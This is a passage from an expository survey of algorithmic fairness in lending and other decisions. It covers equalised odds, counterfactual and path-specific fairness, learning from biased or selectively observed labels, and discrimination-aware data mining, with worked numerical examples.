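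### Two lenders with identical statistics

Equalised odds does not need such a measure because it uses only the label, the group and the score. Hardt and colleagues prove that this also limits what it can detect. A small version of their argument follows, using the base rates from the running example.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
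|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 50 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 6 | 35 | 21 |
| 0.30 | 40 | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 6 |

One lender could produce this table by combining payment records with group membership. In both groups, 70% of repayers have a strong record, 10% a mixed one and 20% a weak one. For defaulters, the shares are 20%, 10% and 70%. Because group A repays more often, the most accurate score also depends on the group. Someone in group B needs a strong record to get a score of 0.60, while a mixed record is enough for someone in group A.

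Another lender could produce the same table by looking only at wealth, which directly affects whether people can repay. It sorts applicants into four wealth bands, in which 84%, 60%, 30% and 11% repay. These rates are the same whichever group applicants belong to, but Group A is richer.

The first lender seems to be profiling applicants by group, and the second doesn't. But both lenders have the same number of applicants with each combination of label, group and score, so any test that uses only those three must give the same result for both. This includes every group criterion from demographic parity to calibration.

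Both lenders violate equalised odds at a threshold of 0.5, and the same decisions would correct both. The first lender could stop using group membership and approve everyone with a strong record. This would approve 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. To make the same decisions, the second lender would have to start using group membership, requiring the top wealth band in group A but only the second band in group B.

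The original proof uses normal distributions. The group A and the label are each 1 or −1, and the first lender sees a feature X₂ equal to the label plus random noise. The first lender's best score is A + X₂. The second lender's best score is wealth, X₃. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of X₃ in each group to match that of A + X₂.

The proof doesn't establish that the wealth-based lender is fair, since past discrimination may explain why group A is richer. Despite the proof, an auditor who knew that one lender used payment records and group membership, and the other used bank balances, could tell them apart immediately. The auditor needs to know what the features mean and how they affect each other, because a spreadsheet containing all the features in unlabelled columns would fit both accounts.

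### Counterfactual fairness

A causal graph represents that kind of knowledge. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable directly affects the second. For the wealth-based lender, arrows run from group to wealth and from wealth to repayment. A full causal model also has an equation for each variable, which calculates it from the variables that point to it and from unobserved background factors (U), such as luck or talent.

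Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use such models to ask whether a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x in group a, every other group a′ and every possible prediction y,

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The notation A←a′ means setting the person's group to a′ in the model. Each side takes three steps to calculate:

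1. Infer the person's background factors from their actual features and group.
2. Set the group to the value in question.
3. Recalculate everything that the group affects, including the prediction.

Suppose a lender adds up points for income and for neighbourhood, and approves anyone with at least 65. According to its causal model, belonging to group A rather than B adds 10 income points and 15 neighbourhood points for everyone. An applicant from group B has 40 points for income and 10 for neighbourhood, a total of 50, so the lender refuses the loan. In group A, the same person would have had 50 and 25, a total of 75, and would have been approved. The decision is not counterfactually fair, although the lender never looked at the applicant's group.

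This differs from comparing the applicant with someone in group A who has the same points. That person would also be refused, but they probably had less favourable background factors.

A prediction is always counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that group membership doesn't affect. Few features on a loan application qualify, so Kusner and colleagues usually estimate the background factors and predict from those. This can require using the protected attribute. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do drivers of a particular race, but only aggression causes accidents. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges drivers of that race. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both car colour and race cancels out the effect of race and is counterfactually fair.

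They also tried the method on data about 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, to predict first-year grades. They believed race and sex affected every available score, including the grades, so they couldn't use any score directly. One of their models estimated each student's underlying "knowledge", which they assumed to be unrelated to race or sex. Another subtracted the average effects of race and sex from each score and used what was left. The typical errors were 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex.

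*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) mentions the hope that causal criteria could escape the impossibility theorems. Kusner and colleagues argue that the conflict becomes irrelevant, because decisions should rest only on the part of the outcome that group membership didn't cause. But a lender still needs to predict who will repay, and the theorems still apply to that prediction. If the lender can work out the background factors exactly, a counterfactually fair score based on them will satisfy demographic parity. If the groups' base rates are 60% and 30%, that score can't also be calibrated within groups. Even a perfect predictor violates counterfactual fairness if group membership affects who repays. Hardt and colleagues raised the same objection to demographic parity.

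### Which routes are legitimate?

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of group membership on a decision as unfair. In *Just Machines*, Castro gives the counterexample of an internship that requires Spanish and selects applicants with a fluency test. Everyone had the chance to study the language, but some Hispanic applicants learned it at home. A non-Hispanic applicant who fails might have passed had they been Hispanic, so the test is not counterfactually fair, but it still seems like a fair way to select interns.

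Path-specific criteria allow for such cases. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) requires the decision to stay the same when the protected attribute changes only along the routes considered unfair. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write a version of this as

E[D(Π, a′) | W] = E[D | W]

where D is the decision (1 for yes, 0 for no), Π is the set of unfair routes, and D(Π, a′) is the decision if the group were a′ along those routes only. The average, E, is taken among people who share the features W. If Π contains every route and W contains every observed feature, this is counterfactual fairness again.

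For the applicant with 50 points, the verdict depends on which routes count as unfair.

| Unfair routes from group to decision | Points if the group changed along them | Decision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only direct use of group membership | 40 + 10 = 50 | Refused | Fair |
| Through income | 50 + 10 = 60 | Refused | Fair |
| Through neighbourhood | 40 + 25 = 65 | Approved | Unfair |
| Through income and neighbourhood | 50 + 25 = 75 | Approved | Unfair |

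Every row has the same lender, applicant and causal model. Someone who thinks income shows who can afford a loan, but neighbourhood mostly reflects segregation, would choose the third row. Someone who blames the income gap on employer discrimination would probably choose the fourth.

The same disagreement arises over admissions to Berkeley, where choice of department explained most of the gap in admission rates between men and women. Kusner and colleagues accept the effect of sex through choice of department because they think applicants control that choice. A critic could reply that schools had steered girls away from the departments with more places. Nilforoshan and colleagues give an example in which race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. An admissions committee might accept the effect of race through preparation but reject a separate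 effect through access to test coaching.

Castro also argues that counterfactual fairness does not guarantee fairness. He imagines a bail tool that labels people high risk if they are mischievous and know the law, neither of which depends on race. Because of where police patrol, none of the white people they arrest know the law. The tool then wrongly labels many innocent Black defendants high risk but no innocent white ones, even though a better tool was available. One could reply that the causal graph is incomplete because it omits the effect of race on who gets arrested, but then a finding of counterfactual fairness is only as reliable as the graph used to reach it.

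### Checking the graph

Data alone can't confirm a causal model of this kind. Suppose half the people in each group have steady jobs, and a lender approves exactly those people. In one model, everyone would have the same job status if they belonged to the other group, so the lender is counterfactually fair. In another, everyone's job status would be reversed, so every decision would change. Both models predict that half of each group will have steady jobs, so even assigning people to groups at random wouldn't show which model is correct.

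Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the untestable parts of a model as conjectures. They suggest looking for decisions that are approximately fair under several competing models. An analyst could instead require only that the averages be equal, which an experiment can test. Mitchell and colleagues call this weaker condition counterfactual parity. Both versions of the example would satisfy it, including the one in which changing group would reverse everyone's decision.

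*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that there is also a question about which alternative world to imagine. For example, the causal graph depends on whether an applicant's parents would have lived in the same town and had the same savings if the applicant had been of another race.

Even with the right graph, the criterion can have strange consequences. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores, where an applicant might have had any score had their race been different. They prove that counterfactual fairness then forces the college to admit everyone with the same probability. The argument is short:

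1. Take the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Their chance must equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group.
2. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone included in it has the maximum. So everyone in the other group has that chance.
3. Anyone in the first group must also have a chance equal to the average in the other group, which is the same maximum.

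If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race didn't affect age, it could select by age but still not by test score. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, other policies admitted more students from the disadvantaged group than the lottery did and produced more graduates.

The result depends on how uncertain the counterfactual scores are. In the lender's model, changing anyone's group shifts their total by exactly 25 points, so the lender can satisfy the criterion by setting group B's cutoff 25 points lower. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such constant effects to be rare. Versions of the criterion that condition on fewer features can avoid the lottery, but another policy would usually still do better on both diversity and graduation.

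### What would it mean to change someone's race or sex?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to causal graphs themselves. An analyst who uses a causal graph assumes that each arrow represents a separate mechanism, which could be altered without changing the others. To find the direct effect of sex on admission to Berkeley, for example, the analyst imagines changing an applicant's sex while holding fixed the department they applied to.

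Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this treats sex as a purely physical trait that then has social effects. In their view, many of those supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society, much as the right to vote is part of being a citizen rather than a result of it. An analyst who changes "sex" while holding these features fixed is no longer studying the social category that makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would rather diagram what makes up the category and then argue openly about which treatment of its members is fair.

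Their objection differs from the familiar one that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, an earlier article by Kohler-Hausmann, had already rejected that as the wrong issue to debate. Kusner and colleagues answer the familiar objection by treating a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible on its own. This answer doesn't settle which of those changes are part of race and which are separate from it.

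Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that many experiments change a signal of race, such as the name on a job application, rather than race itself, and then check whether the decision changes. This method doesn't require assuming that race is a trait separable from its social meaning, and Weinberger considers it compatible with the view that race is socially constructed. He accepts that causal analysis alone can't determine what counts as a signal of race, because that also depends on sociological and moral questions about discrimination.

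The two positions are therefore fairly close. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* criticises studies of perceived race for relying on unstated assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires, but it doesn't call such tests impossible or misguided.

Weinberger's reply works best when a decision-maker responds to a recognisable signal, as when a loan officer reads an applicant's name. How to apply it to the lender that uses only wealth is less clear. An experimenter could change the decision by changing the wealth on an application, but any sensible lender would respond to wealth. Before calling the result racial discrimination, one would have to decide whether wealth served as a signal of race or only as evidence that the applicant could repay.

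## Learning from biased data

Faulty records can make an unfair model look fair, as they did for the lender whose records wrongly listed 10 people in group B as defaulters. Whether anyone can correct for such errors depends on how they arose.

### Five kinds of bad data

Some labels record people's prejudiced decisions. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program written to imitate its human selectors. Its decisions matched theirs 90% to 95% of the time, so it also reproduced their prejudices. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race.

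Other labels are accurate but measure the wrong thing. US hospitals chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted each patient's cost as a stand-in for how sick they were. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%. The scores were well calibrated for cost in both races, so a calibration test against the recorded label would have shown little sign of a problem.

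Arrests are a similar stand-in for crime. The American Civil Liberties Union's *The War on Marijuana in Black and White* (2013) reports that 14% of Black and 12% of white Americans said they had used marijuana in 2010, but Black people were 3.7 times as likely to be arrested for possessing it. One partial remedy for risk tools, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to count only arrests for violent crime, which policing practices are thought to distort less.

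A third problem is that the data may contain too few members of a group. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed people's sex from photos. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The companies had not published their training data, but in two standard collections of face photos, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. The gap in error rates has since shrunk, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

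Features can also be less accurate for one group, even if the labels are right. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are an example. Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, found that when the oximeter gave a seemingly safe reading of 92% to 96%, a blood test showed dangerously low oxygen in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from lending, where "days worked in the past three years" understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave.

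Finally, labels may be selective, meaning that an outcome is visible only after a particular decision. In the New York City records that Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, judges released about 74% of defendants, so nobody knows how many of the other 26% would have missed their court dates if released.

A low income caused by past discrimination doesn't belong on this list if the lender records it correctly. Better data won't remove that inequality.

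### A model that matches the records perfectly

Suppose a lender has no repayment data, so it trains a model on loan officers' past judgements of who was creditworthy. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom really are creditworthy. The officers judged group A correctly but marked 20 of the 50 creditworthy people in group B as uncreditworthy.

The table compares a model that copies the officers exactly with one that is always right.

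| | Copies the officers: A / B | Always right: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 / 30 | 50 / 50 |
| True positive rate, by the records | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| False positive rate, by the records | 0% / 0% | 0% / 29% |
| Actual true positive rate | 100% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
| Actual false positive rate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The model that copies the officers' labels makes no errors when tested against their records, so it satisfies equalised odds on those records, but it actually refuses 40% of the creditworthy people in group B. The model that always judges creditworthiness correctly fails equalised odds on the same records, because it approves 20 of the 70 people in group B whom the officers marked as uncreditworthy.

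Comparing selection rates would expose the copying model, which approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B. But suppose the officers had been right, and only 30 people in group B were creditworthy. The applications, the records, the model and the gap in selection rates would all be the same. A lender that closed the gap by approving 20 more people in group B would then make 20 bad loans.

### Trusting the data or assuming equality

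Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe the two stories as different assumptions about the world. They distinguish the "construct space", the qualities a decision should depend on, from the "observed space", what someone has measured. A college might care about applicants' grit, for example, but have only their answers to a survey about it.

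One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements preserve how similar people really are, up to a small error. If so, a college that treats people with similar measurements alike will also treat people with similar abilities alike.

The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities that matter. If so, a large difference between the groups' measurements must come from how those qualities were measured. Friedler and colleagues use the term structural bias for measurement that distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them. They prove that, if "we're all equal" holds, treating the groups alike in decisions guarantees non-discrimination as they define it.

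If the groups really differ, the guarantee fails. Equalising the decisions then disadvantages the better-qualified group, whose members get worse decisions than less qualified people in the other group. The assumptions also don't cover every case, because biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference. In the lending example, the true number of creditworthy people in group B could be 40.

No amount of data from the loan officers would settle this, because none of it contains the truth about group B. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), which proposes a way to trade off conflicting fairness criteria, acknowledges that its method can't correct for records that misrepresent reality in a biased way, and that the available data usually can't fully settle whether they do. Other evidence can help. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to compare costs with patients' illnesses, and drug surveys provide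 a check on arrests. The lender could give loans to some applicants its officers rejected and see who repays.

"We're all equal" can also be a moral position. Friedler and colleagues note that someone might accept that the groups now differ but think a college should disregard differences caused by, say, worse schools. Following the economist John Roemer, they suggest that the choice between the assumptions may depend on when in a person's life opportunities should be made equal, which evidence about current ability would not resolve.

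### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy

A fairness constraint normally lowers accuracy because it rules out some models. But if the labels are biased, a constraint can rule out the model that best fits them, which may be far from the best one. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that requiring equal opportunity on the biased data can recover the most accurate model exactly.

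In one example that fits their assumptions, a lender has records on 200 people in group A and 100 in group B, and half of each group would repay. The best possible rule approves half of each group, and 90% of those it approves would repay, as would 10% of those it refuses. The records are correct for group A, but for group B they wrongly list as defaulters a random 60% of the people who would repay.

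| Rule | Recorded mistakes: A | Recorded mistakes: B | Recorded total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for A, refuse all of B | 20 | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| Best rule for both | 20 | 34 | 54 | 30 |
| Refuse everyone | 100 | 20 | 120 | 150 |
| Approve everyone | 100 | 80 | 180 | 150 |

An ordinary learning algorithm minimises recorded mistakes, so it would refuse everyone in group B. That rule has a true positive rate of 90% in group A and 0% in group B, so it violates equal opportunity. To satisfy equal opportunity while refusing everyone in group B, the lender would have to refuse everyone in group A too, which would add 80 recorded mistakes. The best rule for both groups makes the fewest recorded mistakes of all the rules that satisfy equal opportunity.

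Blum and Stangl's proof has three steps:

1. **The best rule passes the test on the biased data.** The false records affect repayers at random, whether the best rule would approve them or not. In group B, 45 of the 50 actual repayers are above its cutoff, as are 18 of the 20 recorded ones. Both shares are 90%, the same as in group A.
2. **Any other rule that passes can be simplified.** Compared with the best rule, it may approve some people wrongly and refuse others wrongly. Shrinking both differences together keeps the recorded true positive rate fixed and never adds recorded mistakes. It ends with a rule that departs from the best one in only one direction, by the same amount in both groups.
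3. **Only three candidates remain.** The number of recorded mistakes changes in a straight line with the size of that departure, so the minimum is at one end: the best rule, refusing everyone, or approving everyone.

The best rule wins if it makes fewer recorded mistakes than the other two. The full theorem also allows for missing records. Let r be group B's share of the population and η the best rule's error rate. In group B, a share β₁ of the positives and β₀ of the negatives make it into the data, and a share ν of those positives are then mislabelled. The two conditions are

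(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first compares the best rule with refusing everyone, and the second compares it with approving everyone. Both hold for any amount of this kind of bias if group B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

Equalised odds, the stricter criterion, would not work in the example because it rules out the best rule. Measured on the recorded labels, that rule's false positive rate is 10% in group A and 40% in group B (32 of 80). If the mislabelled 60% of group B's repayers were missing from the data instead, both false positive rates would be 10%, and equalised odds would work too.

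Demographic parity does the reverse. With the missing records, the best rule would approve 23 of the 70 people left in group B, or 33%, but 50% of group A, so it would violate parity. With the mislabelled records, parity would lead to the best rule in this example, which approves half of each group, although Blum and Stangl call parity inadequate for such records too. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) later worked out exactly when parity succeeds, in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*

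### How far the result reaches

The theorem assumes equal base rates, so it doesn't cover the lender whose groups repay at 60% and 30%. As a case where this assumption might hold, Blum and Stangl point to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates despite very different arrest rates. The theorem also assumes that group A's records are correct, that the best rule is equally accurate in both groups, and that the lender has unlimited data.

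Group A has to be large enough that refusing everyone would produce more recorded mistakes than the best rule. If group A had only 20 people, the best rule would produce 36 recorded mistakes and refusing everyone would produce 30, so the constraint would lead the lender to refuse both groups.

The assumption that mislabelling is random within group B is probably the hardest to defend. The model that copied the loan officers matches their records exactly, so it satisfies equal opportunity on those records and the constraint would leave it unchanged. To copy the officers, the model must have identified the 20 creditworthy people they had marked down, which it could have done if those people all lived in one neighbourhood, for example. Prejudice often affects some members of a group more than others, and a flexible model can learn that pattern.

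Sharma and Deshpande prove that Blum and Stangl's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also let the best rule's error rate vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit that is less than one half and the base rates remain equal. For arbitrary data, their result requires either that the most accurate model already satisfies equal opportunity and is robust in a specified sense, or that the model can decline to decide a small share of cases at a penalty. A lender with biased records can't easily check whether its most accurate model is already fair.

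### Reweighting and rechecking

The lender could instead correct the data by giving some records more weight. In the example, the records for group B include 20 repayers and 80 defaulters, while those for group A include equal numbers of each. Counting each recorded repayer in group B four times makes the proportions match. Group B then has 72 weighted repayers and 32 defaulters above the best rule's cutoff, so the algorithm approves these people. It refuses those below the cutoff, where there are 8 weighted repayers and 48 defaulters. The algorithm therefore learns the best rule without a fairness constraint.

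Blum and Stangl show that reweighting fails when two kinds of bias offset each other. Suppose group B has 100 people who would repay and 300 who would default, and group A has the same proportions. Two-thirds of group B's defaulters are missing from the data, and half its repayers are mislabelled as defaulters. The records then show 50 repayers and 150 defaulters, which is still one in four, so the lender sees no imbalance to correct. But half the people the best rule would approve are recorded as defaulters, so refusing everyone in group B is as accurate on the records as the best rule. Equal opportunity still recovers the best rule if group A is large enough.

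Adriaensen and colleagues build the suspected bias into training. The user specifies, for each group, how often a true label that is positive is recorded as negative, and the reverse. The model predicts the true label, and the program uses these rates to work out the probable recorded label. The user has to know the rates or estimate them from a small sample with both true and recorded labels. If the program learns the rates and the model together, several combinations fit equally well, and it can't identify the right one.

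Even a small sample can help a lot. If the lender with the prejudiced officers rechecked 35 of the 70 people in group B whom the officers had marked down, it would expect to find 10 who were creditworthy. That would suggest about 20 among all 70, and the lender could then distinguish between the two explanations, which it could not do from the original records.

### Bias added to real admissions scores

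These remedies are hard to test because researchers rarely know the correct labels. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, got around this by treating existing scores as correct and adding bias to them. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, most of which had scores between 10 and 17. They raised men's scores and lowered women's by random amounts averaging b points, for values of b from 0 to 2.5.

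They then trained models on the applications' text, converted into lists of numbers called embeddings. The models did not get the applicants' sex as an input, but it could be predicted almost perfectly from the embeddings. Switching names, pronouns and similar cues from female to male shifted the models' scores by about 91% of the added gap between the sexes. At the highest level of bias, selecting the top 20% admitted almost no women and lowered the average true score of those admitted.

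Isley and colleagues compared several remedies:

- Removing cues such as names and pronouns from the text left enough information for a model to rank a random man and woman correctly by sex 81% of the time.
- Removing the statistical link between sex and the embeddings pushed admissions towards demographic parity, which hurt women because they were the better-qualified group.
- Averaging the predictions for a male and a female version of each application also hurt women. With unbiased scores the original model had slightly favoured them, apparently because sex stood in for relevant qualities that the embeddings had missed, and averaging removed that advantage.
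- Replacing the embeddings with 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant worked best. Language models scored each application on these criteria, and the resulting classes had the most women and the highest true scores at every level of bias.

The models with the most information predicted the biased scores better than the criteria did, but they predicted the true scores worse. A college that chose a model by how well it predicted past decisions would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

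The criteria succeeded partly because of how the experiment was designed. The "true" scores came from the admissions staff who helped choose the criteria, and the added bias depended only on sex. When Isley and colleagues instead simulated a bias towards graduates in economics, business and engineering, subjects that the criteria included, the quality of the class fell as the bias grew.

In a well-known case, an Amazon hiring model marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and most people blamed prejudice in past hiring. The slight preference for women under unbiased labels also suggests another explanation. Isley and colleagues point out that missing features could have had the same effect if the model used sex as a proxy for them.

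Other researchers try to identify which labels are wrong. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) relabelled 20% of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 4s. They then estimated which training images had contributed most to the model's mistakes on test images. This method flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. But the test images had correct labels, which a lender with biased records wouldn't have.

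Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, look for bias in hand-drawn image outlines, such as the edges of skin lesions, without needing correct outlines. They flag places where a model's confident prediction differs from the drawn outline. Their correction still requires choosing the group with the better outlines. One version picks the group that the model fits more easily, though that group's images may simply be easier to segment. A model's internal representations can also show signs of biased labels.

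### Outcomes that nobody sees

The lender in the running example approves 94 of its 200 applicants and learns only whether those 94 repay. Of the approved applicants, 48 of 56 in group A repay, and 24 of 38 in group B do. If the lender treated them as typical of all applicants in their groups, it would estimate the base rates of repayment at 86% for A and 63% for B, when they are 60% and 30%.

The lender also can't measure equal opportunity using only the applicants it accepted. Everyone in that sample got a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups, however unfair the lender is. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap measured this way is always zero.

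Without further assumptions, the lender can only set bounds on its true positive rate in each group. Anywhere from none to all of the 44 people it refused in group A might have repaid, so its rate there is between 52% (48/92) and 100%. In group B it is between 28% (24/86) and 100%. The real rates are both 80%, but the data are compatible with a large gap in either direction. If the lender assumes that the people it refused are no more likely to repay than those it approved in the same group, the lower bounds rise to 56% and 38%.

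Predicting the missing outcomes gives a single answer, but it may be wrong. Suppose the lender's model wrongly predicts that none of the refused applicants in group B would have repaid, but correctly predicts how many in group A would have. The estimated true positive rates are then 100% for group B and 80% for group A. The lender would seem to favour group B only because of the model's error.

A more reliable method is to approve at random some applicants the lender would otherwise refuse, and reweight the results. With ten times as many applicants, the lender would refuse 440 people in group A and 620 in group B. It could approve one in ten of them and count each one ten times. On average, 12 of the 44 trial loans in group A and 6 of the 62 in group B would be repaid, which gives the correct estimates of 120 and 60 people who would have repaid if approved. If a default costs as much as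 a repaid loan earns, the trial would reduce the lender's profit from 500 to 430 and leave 88 people with loans they couldn't repay.

This kind of reweighting requires overlap, which means that anyone the lender might refuse must have had some chance of approval. If the lender never approves people with empty credit files, it has no borrowers like them to weight more heavily.

Valdrighi and colleagues' method combines predictions with reweighting and encourages the lender to approve enough uncertain applicants to learn from. They tested it in a lending simulation where repayments and defaults change borrowers' credit scores, as in their study of the delayed cost of unfairness. The table shows the average gap in true positive rates and the final funds of a lender that started with 1,000.

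| Method | Actual gap | Final funds |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Three methods that measured fairness only among accepted applicants | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Corrected for selective labels | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| Corrected, but never approving the least promising applicants | 0.05 | 1,326 |
| A fairness method given everyone's true outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |

The three uncorrected methods detected no gap to close, so they behaved much like the one that maximised profit. The correction closed most of the gap but reduced the lender's gains by about 60%. It worked less well in a simulation of school admissions, where the goal was for both groups to be equally likely to pass an exam. No method reduced the gap in their chances of passing below 0.12, partly because the students' starting positions largely determined their results.

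*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies which combinations of accuracy and fairness are possible when some outcomes are missing. The data determine these combinations exactly if past decisions depended only on recorded features and people with any given features had some chance of either decision. A loan officer who also judged applicants by their manner in an interview would violate the first condition. Even without an exact answer, it may be possible to show that a lender could do better.

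Without those conditions, Liu and colleagues derive bounds for the case where fairness means equal selection rates. Sometimes the bounds show that the existing algorithm is not among the best available, whatever the missing outcomes were. The researchers can then construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. This could help a plaintiff in a US disparate-impact case who needs to show a less discriminatory alternative. The work is theoretical so far, and software and applications to real data are still in development.

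### Decisions that become new data

A lender that retrains its model every year uses data that its own decisions helped create. If it refuses everyone in group B because their credit files are empty, next year's records will contain no new borrowers from group B. The files stay empty, and the lender never finds out that some of these people would have repaid.

Policing can make crime records more biased over time. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Each day the police send a patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records one more crime there. After 100 days, the first district has 160 recorded crimes and the second still has 40, though both still have the same amount of crime.

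Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, found signs of this danger when they ran a predictive policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although survey data suggested that drug use was similar across races. When they increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent the police, it assigned a higher probability to crime being in those places. Sending some patrols to randomly chosen districts would serve the same purpose as the lender's trial loans, but residents there would then face searches and arrests for the sake of better data.

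## Methods of discrimination-aware learning

In the late 2000s, computer scientists began to treat discrimination as a problem in data mining, the search for patterns in large sets of records. Some worked on discovery, or finding discriminatory patterns in past decisions, and others on prevention, or learning a model that won't repeat them. Most of these methods predate equalised odds and aim at demographic parity or something close to it.

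### Finding discriminatory rules

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, looked for discrimination in rules of the form A, B → C. Here A is a group that might suffer discrimination, B is a context, such as people who want to buy a used car, and C is an outcome. The confidence of a rule, written conf(A, B → C), is the share of people with features A and B who got outcome C. The extended lift of the rule is

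conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C)

*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010), the longer version of the paper, gives a made-up example in which 25% of people in New York City get a bad credit rating, but 75% of Black people there do. The extended lift is the ratio of these two rates, which is 3. The analyst chooses a limit, α, and treats any rule whose extended lift reaches it as discriminatory.

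The lift compares the group with everyone in the context, including the group itself, so it is smaller than the ratio from a direct comparison of two groups. The lender in the running example refuses 62% of group B and 53% of all applicants, a lift of 1.17, although it refuses group B 1.41 times as often as group A.

Measured discrimination also depends on which outcome is compared. In German credit records, among people who wanted a used car and had no checking account, 84.6% of non-single women got a good rating, compared with 96.3% of the whole group. The disparity looks small by this measure, with a lift of 0.88, but much larger for bad ratings, which went to 15.4% of the women and 3.7% of the whole group, a lift of 4.15. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore define a stricter test that checks both outcomes.

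Rules can also expose redlining in data that don't record race. Suppose 95% of people in one New York neighbourhood get a bad rating, and the census shows that 80% of its residents are Black. Of every 100 residents, only 5 get a good rating, so even if all 5 are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents (94%) get a bad one. The rate for the whole city is 25%, so the lift, which is the ratio of the two rates, is at least 3.7.

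Searching records on 1,000 people, Ruggieri and colleagues extracted 20 million rules that mentioned a potentially disadvantaged group and applied to at least three people. One of the most striking had a lift of 9, but this could easily be due to chance. Among 18 people with large savings who had been in their jobs for one to four years, only 2 had bad ratings, and both were over 52. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) added tests of statistical significance. But with 20 million rules, a test that raises a false alarm once in a thousand times could still flag 20,000 rules in data without any discrimination, so a high lift is best treated as a reason to investigate further.

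An analyst can also use the rules to prevent discrimination. In *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining*, Hajian (2013) alters the records before model training so that discriminatory rules become legitimate ones.

### Changing the training data

In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) describe the problem of preventing discrimination as learning an accurate classifier with little discrimination from labelled records. They define discrimination as the gap between two groups' selection rates. They also want the classifier to approve about as many people as were approved in the records, and to work without data on anyone's group when it makes decisions.

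They measure accuracy against the recorded labels even when those labels may be biased. They admit that this is debatable, but argue that any alternative would require assumptions about which people had the wrong labels.

One of their methods, which they call massaging, changes some labels. Recall the loan officers whose records mark 50 of 100 applicants in group A as creditworthy and 30 of 100 in group B. The number of labels to change in each group is

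M = gap × (size of A × size of B) / total = 0.2 × (100 × 100) / 200 = 10

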